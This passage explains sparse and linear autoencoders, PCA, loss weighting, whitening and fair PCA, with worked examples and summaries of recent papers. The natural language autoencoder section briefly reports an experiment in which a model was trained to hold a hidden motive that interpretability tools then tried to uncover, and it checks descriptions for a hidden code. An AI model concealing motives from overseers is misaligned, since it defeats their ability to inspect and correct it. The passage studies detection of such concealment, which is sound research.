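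Even after one component is removed, the Qwen SAE leaves 22% of the other variance unexplained. Across whole dictionaries, only 44–68% of entries recur between runs, much as before. Delisle and Tan cite a study by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the space spanned by a group of entries is more stable than the entries themselves, as it is in linear autoencoders.

### What a larger dictionary adds

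In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for dictionary entries that represented particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) summarises the result as showing that how often a concept occurred predicted whether an SAE would learn it. More common concepts get their own entries in smaller dictionaries. This orders concepts by the dictionary size they need, but does not show which ones a single SAE learns first during training.

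*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains the order with a simple model in which every pattern has size 1 when present and lies in its own direction. A pattern that occurs in a share p of the inputs adds p to the average loss if the dictionary has no entry for it. An entry that reproduces the pattern perfectly, with no penalty for using it, removes that loss. The best dictionary with N entries therefore contains the N most frequent patterns, and widening it adds the next most frequent. A rare pattern is added once the dictionary is wide enough, but more training at the same width would not add it.

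This no longer holds if some patterns can use many entries. For instance, a pattern whose values lie on a circle takes up two dimensions. An SAE can cover the circle with entries that point in different directions, and adding more entries keeps lowering the loss slightly. Michaud and colleagues call such multidimensional patterns feature manifolds.

Suppose a circular pattern occurs in half of the inputs, and its loss with n entries is 1/√n. Going from 10 entries to 11 lowers the average loss by 0.5 × (1/√10 − 1/√11), or about 0.0074. A first entry for a simple pattern that occurs in 0.5% of the inputs would lower it by 0.005. At the optimum, the circle therefore gets an eleventh entry and the rare pattern gets none.

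More generally, suppose the frequency of the ith most common pattern is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on each pattern falls as 1/n^β when n entries represent it. If β is smaller than α, the number of patterns in a dictionary of N entries grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of entries that represent new patterns shrinks towards zero. In one simulation, where only the most common pattern could absorb extra entries, a dictionary of 100 million entries contained 3 million patterns.

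Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real SAEs. Their strongest evidence against it comes from artificial patterns that varied in strength as well as direction, which they consider more realistic. SAEs used only about two entries per dimension for these patterns and gained almost nothing from more. If real SAEs covered a manifold with many entries, those entries would point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, few entries had such close neighbours, and in the closest pairs they examined, one entry in each pair was never active.

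### The part that does not shrink

Engels and colleagues studied the SAE's error, which is the difference between an activation and its reconstruction. For an optimal linear autoencoder, this error is a linear function of the input, so a linear regression could predict all of it. If an SAE misses whole directions, a linear regression should predict part of its error too.

Engels and colleagues fitted such regressions to SAEs for Gemma 2 models and tested them on new activations. The regressions predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. They interpret this as a sign that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. They ruled out that the reconstructions are merely too small, because the predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

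The experiments left out the first 200 tokens of each text, so massive activations on the first token cannot explain the result.

The linearly predictable part of the error was smaller in wider dictionaries. With the number of active entries fixed, the unpredictable part stayed at a nearly constant fraction of the total variance in the middle layers and fell slightly in other layers. Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part contains patterns that a wider dictionary can still learn, while the rest may consist of nonlinear combinations that an SAE's design prevents it from ever representing.

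Other tests gave this distinction some support. An SAE trained on the unpredictable part of the error had a higher FVU than one trained on the predictable part (0.59 versus 0.54), and the entries it learned were harder to interpret. A better method of choosing the active entries reduced total FVU by 3–5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part. The unpredictable part still matters, because both parts damaged the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

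Larger and smaller SAEs had their largest errors on mostly the same tokens. Widening the dictionary therefore lowers the average error without removing the differences between easy and difficult tokens.

### A code made of text

Even when an SAE reconstructs well, someone has to work out what each entry represents, usually by looking at texts that activate it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this step by making the code a written description. The encoder is a copy of the language model that takes an activation and writes a few short paragraphs. The decoder is a second, shortened copy that reads the description and produces an activation.

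The encoder and decoder are both trained to reduce the usual squared reconstruction loss. The decoder can learn by ordinary gradient descent, but gradients do not pass through a choice of words, so the encoder is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to length one so that a few very large activations cannot dominate the loss.

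This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. To get readable text, the researchers first train the encoder on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalise it for changing too much. The explained variance was about 30–40% after the initial training and rose to 60–80% with further training.

One test used a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the autoencoder's description of the model's activations mentioned "rabbit" as a rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, decoded both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme accordingly only about half the time, but this is still evidence that the description captured something the model uses.

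The descriptions also contain false statements, including quotations that are not in the text. On average, removing true statements raised the reconstruction error more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two networks do not seem to rely on a hidden code in the wording.

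Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. They did across five tests on three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On a classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The writing got worse during training, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

Anthropic uses the method to look for motives that a model does not mention in its answers. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive. An automated investigator with access to the descriptions identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it used other tools.

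### Scores that rise and then fall

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that better reconstruction does not always produce more useful descriptions. They trained natural language autoencoders on activations from Qwen3-8B and repeatedly tested them during 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. They averaged the results over 12 runs, with three random starts for each of four versions of the method.

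One test used MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The encoder described the activation just before the answer, and another language model judged whether the description named a plausible solution technique. A second test checked whether descriptions of prose from 1700 to 1920 revealed when it was written. Qwen3-8B usually identified the period more accurately from the descriptions than from the prose itself.

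Every score improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the scores for MATH and historical period fell while reconstruction continued to improve. Some other scores stayed level, and two kept rising for most of training. One of these measured whether descriptions revealed a word the model had learned to keep secret, and the other measured whether they mentioned a concept the researchers had added to the activations.

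Bazzani and Mossing tentatively suggest that the lost information was still in the activations but did not reduce the reconstruction error enough for the encoder to include it. The encoder can write at most 150 tokens, so a detail that helps the decoder can take the place of one that would help a human reader. The CMS autoencoder described earlier had a similar problem. Its ability to detect anomalies fell while its reconstruction of normal jets improved.

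At the extreme, a description could help the decoder by repeating the original text. In a version that received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens, the descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens, compared with 2.8 in the basic version. A decoder trained on only the last 12 tokens of the original text explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for this version's full descriptions. Much of the reconstruction could therefore come from copied text rather than an explanation of what the model was computing. However, Bazzani and Mossing did not find that copying had seriously harmed the test scores.

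Adding a reward for true statements and a penalty for false ones throughout training made the descriptions vague, but adding them for only the last 50 rounds made the descriptions more accurate without a similar loss of detail.

Bazzani and Mossing did not measure principal components, so the information lost as the scores fell may not have been in low-variance directions. In a linear autoencoder that is too narrow, a small trace of a minor component can disappear as larger components fill the code. But their networks were first trained on descriptions of the text instead of starting from small random weights. Measuring the reconstruction error along each component after 100 and 500 rounds would show whether reconstruction had worsened along the directions that carry the mathematical technique or the historical period.

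## Changing the loss so that minor directions count

An autoencoder ranks directions by variance because squared error gives every direction the same weight. A designer can change this ranking by giving some directions, samples or groups more weight. If the code is too narrow, though, capturing one pattern means losing part of another.

### Weighting the directions

Let M be a symmetric d × d matrix with positive eigenvalues, and replace the usual loss with the average of

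(x − x̂)ᵀM(x − x̂).

If M is diagonal, it multiplies the squared error in each coordinate by a separate weight. Let M^½ be the symmetric, positive matrix whose square is M, and let y = M^½x and ŷ = M^½x̂. The weighted loss is then the ordinary squared error ‖y − ŷ‖². Every linear autoencoder for x corresponds to one for y with the same code width, whose encoder includes the inverse of M^½ and whose decoder includes M^½. The best solution is therefore PCA on M^½x, whose covariance matrix is M^½ΣM^½. Multiplying ŷ by the inverse of M^½ gives the reconstruction x̂ in the original units.

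In the running example, a weight of m on the rare scratch pattern x₄ gives it a weighted variance of 0.0396m. This exceeds the variance of x₃ once m is above about 25.3, that of x₂ above about 101, and that of x₁ above about 227. With k = 3 and a weight of 30, the network keeps x₄ and drops x₃, which raises the ordinary loss from 0.0396 to 1 and the FVU from 0.28% to 7.1%.

With k = 4, the weight changes only the speed of learning, which is proportional to weight times variance. At a weight of 25.3, x₄ reaches half strength at about t = 3.5 instead of 87. The cut-off from an L2 penalty also applies to the weighted variance, so with μ = 0.05 a weight of 1.27 is enough to keep the penalty from removing the pattern.

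Allen, Grosenick and Taylor (2011), in *A Generalized Least Squares Matrix Decomposition*, proved a more general version of this rule, which weights samples as well as directions and allows some weights to be zero. They were interested in brain scans, where the leading components often reflect correlated noise instead of brain activity. If the noise covariance is known, its inverse is a natural choice for M. Suppose noise accounts for 6 of the 9 units of variance in x₁ and 1 of the 4 in x₂. Dividing each total variance by its noise variance gives 1.5 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, so x₂ now ranks first.

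Weights can also come from how other software uses the data. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains SAEs to preserve a language model's later computation instead of the activations themselves. For small errors, the change in the model's output is roughly J(x − x̂), where J is the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to x. Its squared length is (x − x̂)ᵀJᵀJ(x − x̂), so this training resembles using M = JᵀJ, with a different M for each input. When both kinds of SAE worsened the model's predictions by a similar amount, these SAEs reproduced the directions of the original activations much less accurately than ordinary SAEs did, although the ordinary SAEs also used more active entries.

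Even when a designer sets no weights, the units of measurement act as weights. Recording x₄ in millimetres instead of centimetres is the same as giving it a weight of 100. Many statisticians therefore divide each variable by its standard deviation, which amounts to PCA on the correlation matrix. Doubling one variable then has no effect on the result, as *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical study of atomic charges, points out.

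### Whitening

If the variables are correlated, standardising them still leaves some directions with more variance than others. The two exam scores each have variance 5 and their covariance is 3, so their correlation is 0.6 and the principal components of the standardised scores have variances 1.6 and 0.4. Whitening makes both variances 1. It corresponds to M = Σ⁻¹, which weights each component by one over its variance.

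All modes then grow at the same rate from equal starts, and the loss no longer weights any direction more than another. In the running example with k = 3, dropping any one of the four coordinates, or any direction that mixes them in whitened units, adds exactly 1 to the loss. The starting weights determine which direction the network drops, so it may still drop the scratch.

Whitening also gives noise the same weight as signal. If a fifth coordinate contained only sensor noise with variance 0.0001, its errors would get a weight of 10,000. A network with k = 4 could then reproduce the noise and drop x₁. Software usually limits this by adding a small constant ε to each variance before dividing, so a component with variance λ ends up with variance λ/(λ + ε). With ε = 0.001, the scratch has a variance of 0.98 and the noise 0.09.

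In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) studied how whitening can make networks generalise worse to new data. In a linear model with a single matrix, stopping training early filters out low-variance directions. By t = 3, the model has learned 95% of a direction with variance 1 but only 11% of one with variance 0.04, which helps if the low-variance directions are mostly noise. After whitening, the model has learned 95% of both by then, so stopping early no longer filters out that noise.

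Wadia and colleagues also proved a result that applies well beyond linear models. If the first layer is fully connected and its random starting weights favour no direction, gradient descent can use the inputs only through the dot products between samples. When there are no more samples than dimensions, whitening makes all the training samples perpendicular to one another, so the dot products no longer show which samples are alike. In that case, whitening the training and test data together prevents any generalisation. Wadia and colleagues expect little harm when there are far more samples than dimensions. This should be true of SAEs, which train on millions of tokens, each represented by a few thousand numbers.

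### Whitened activations

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and SAEs with the TopK rule, and averaged the scores over both models and several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Higher is better on every measure:

| Measure | L1, standard | L1, whitened | TopK, standard | TopK, whitened |
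|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Language model's predictions preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Classifying text from one SAE entry | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading cue, such as gender | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Disabling one class without harming others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved classification by about five percentage points for both designs and reduced explained variance by about four points. On the last two measures, only the SAEs with an L1 penalty improved significantly. The paper reports gains of 54% and 372%, but the whitened L1 scores were still below those of the standard TopK SAEs.

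Minor directions may not have caused the improvement. Sarawatula and Klindt write that they converted the output back to the original units before computing the reconstruction loss. In that case, the errors had their usual weights, and whitening would not change the optimum of a plain linear autoencoder. It could still affect an SAE through the starting weights, the course of training and the L1 penalty, which applied to the whitened code. But Sarawatula and Klindt also say that their method gives all directions equal importance and may use capacity on noise, which fits a loss computed in whitened units instead.

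Delisle and Tan whitened activations too, as one of several alternatives to removing the first principal component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening raised the total FVU from 0.040% to 0.096% but lowered the FVU outside the first component from 32.3% to 19.6%. It also made the language model's predictions more accurate when the reconstructions replaced the original activations. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, whitening also raised the total FVU, but it changed the FVU outside the first component by less than half a percentage point.

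The Qwen result is almost the same as the 20.1% that Delisle and Tan got by removing the first component, probably because they set the constant ε to one ten-thousandth of the largest variance. In Qwen, this is about 300 times the average variance of the other components, so the procedure shrank the first component and left the relative sizes of most others nearly unchanged. The result is therefore weak evidence about full whitening.

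### Weighting the samples

Instead of weighting x₄ alone, the designer could give every scratched part a weight of w in the average. This also gives more weight to x₁, x₂ and x₃ on those parts, so w has to be larger than the 25.3 needed when only x₄ is weighted. Without centring, the weighted sum of squares per part is 0.01 × w × 2² = 0.04w for x₄ and 0.99 + 0.01w for x₃, so x₄ overtakes x₃ when w exceeds 33.

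This calculation assumes the network has no output bias. With a bias, the network can output the weighted mean of x₄, and only the variance around that mean counts. As shown earlier, a pattern of size 2 has a variance of at most 1, reached when it makes up half the data. A weight of 99 therefore makes the variance of x₄ equal to that of x₃, and no weight can make it larger.

Sample weights are more effective against slow learning. With k = 4 and an output bias, a weight of 10 raises the variance of x₄ to 0.33 and reduces its half-time from 87 to about 10.

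Setting a sample's weight to zero removes it from training, which can make reconstruction much worse. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs without the tokens that had extremely large activations. When they tested the GPT-2 SAE on all tokens, its squared error was 3.5 times the error from always returning the mean. Even on ordinary tokens, the FVU outside the first component barely improved in GPT-2, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it rose from 27.8% to 34.3%.

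Weighting the scratched parts requires knowing which parts are scratched. Some methods avoid this requirement by giving more weight to samples with large errors. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) does this for SAEs that specialise in rare concepts, using a "tilted" loss that weights each sample in proportion to e^(tℓ), where ℓ is its current loss. When t is large, training concentrates on the samples with the largest losses. The resulting SAEs cover more rare concepts but give less precise control over each one.

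In the running example with k = 3, setting t = 0.9 would initially give a scratched part 34 times the weight of an unscratched one. But if the network then dropped x₃, ordinary parts with extreme values of x₃ would have the largest errors. If x₃ is Gaussian, the most extreme of 10,000 parts is about four standard deviations from the mean, so its squared error would be about 16, compared with 3.92 for a missed scratch. Minimising the largest error therefore favours keeping x₃. Error-based weights give priority to whatever the network reconstructs worst, which may be a rare pattern, an outlier or noise.

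They can also leave easy samples undertrained. *Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection* (2026) describes this problem in methods that set one error threshold for a whole batch and shrink the gradients wherever the error falls below it, so that images that are easy to reconstruct contribute little to training. The paper proposes picking out the hard regions of each image separately.

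### Fair PCA

Groups may need different directions even if they contribute equal numbers of samples. When Samadi and colleagues sampled photographs of men's and women's faces with equal probability, PCA still had higher errors for women. They proposed fair PCA, which minimises the largest excess loss of any group. A group's excess loss is its average error minus the average error it would have under the best projection for that group alone. They proved that with two groups, the best solution gives both the same excess loss.

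In the earlier example of two equally large groups, with variances of 9 and 1 along different axes, ordinary PCA with k = 1 gives an excess loss of 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. Fair PCA rotates the projection by about 18° to make both excess losses 0.9, which lowers the second group's loss by 0.1 but raises the first group's by 0.9.

Other definitions of fairness give very different answers. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) considers maximising the smallest variance captured in any group, or the smallest fraction of a group's variance captured. For the same two groups:

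| Criterion | Angle from first axis | Captured in first group | Captured in second group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 0° | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Smallest possible largest excess loss | 18° | 90% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Largest possible smallest fraction captured | 45° | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Largest possible smallest variance captured | 72° | 10% | 90% | 4.1 |

Fair PCA has no simple formula. Samadi and colleagues first solved an easier problem in which the network may keep a fraction of a direction, as long as the fractions add up to k. They then adjusted the solution so that at most two fractions lie strictly between 0 and 1. The resulting code has at most k + 1 values, and its largest excess loss is no higher than that of the best fair code with k values. For G groups, the method may need G − 1 extra values.

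Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness*, proved that two groups need no extra value. For G groups, their method needs at most √(2G + ¼) − 3/2 extra values, rounded down, so ten groups need at most three instead of nine. They also proved that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard when the number of groups can grow, even with k = 1, so an efficient exact method for every case is unlikely.

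In practice, Samadi and colleagues solved the easier problem by repeatedly reweighting the groups and running ordinary PCA, usually 10 to 20 times. In *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, Xu, Yang and Wood (2026) add λ times the largest excess loss to the average loss, where λ is the strength of the penalty, not an eigenvalue. Reweighting alone is enough if the best weights leave a gap between the kth and (k + 1)th eigenvalues of the reweighted covariance matrix. The solution is then ordinary PCA on that matrix.

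A small penalty can lower the worst group's loss by much more than it raises the average loss. Ordinary PCA minimises the average loss, so turning its projection slightly raises that loss only in proportion to the square of the angle, while the worst group's loss can fall in proportion to the angle itself. Suppose the second group varies at 45° to the first instead of at a right angle. Turning the ordinary PCA projection by one degree then lowers the second group's excess loss by 0.017 and raises the average loss by 0.0014.

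Xu and colleagues also describe cases in which small penalties have no effect. In one of them, the two groups at right angles, the projection does not move until λ reaches 4, and then it jumps to 18°.

Fair PCA can strongly favour a rare pattern. If scratched and unscratched parts are treated as two groups, the 1% of parts with scratches count as much as the other 99%. With k = 3 and no output bias, the best compromise keeps x₁, x₂ and a mixture of x₃ and x₄. Both groups then have an excess loss of about 0.75, and the average loss rises from 0.04 to about 0.76.

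Fair PCA needs group labels, but *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) looks for a badly represented group without them. It sorts the samples by reconstruction error and puts the half with the largest errors in one group. With 10,000 parts and k = 3, that group would contain all 100 scratched parts and 4,900 unscratched ones, so someone would still have to look for the pattern within it.

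### Choosing a remedy

Reweighting is often unnecessary, because longer training or a wider code may recover the scratch without sacrificing x₃. The table compares the remedies for x₄:

| Why x₄ is missing | Longer training | Wider code | More weight on x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stopped early, k = 4 | Recovers it | No help | Recovers it sooner |
| Code too narrow, k = 3 | No help | Recovers it, if training is long enough | Recovers it above a weight of 25.3, but x₃ is lost |
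| L2 penalty of 0.05, k = 4 | No help | No help | Recovers part of it above a weight of about 1.26 |
| No scratches in the training data | No help | No help | No help |

When the code can't be made wider, for example because it has to fit a fixed amount of storage, the weights in the loss determine what the network gives up. This happens in nonlinear networks too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small network with a ReLU decoder and a code width of 8, trained on 32 artificial features. Every feature had the same distribution and was absent from 95% of the samples, but each feature's error had 0.9 times the weight of the previous feature's. A linear autoencoder with an output bias would have kept the eight features with the largest weights. The ReLU network was able to represent 22 features well because few were present at once, and it dropped the 10 with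 the smallest weights entirely.
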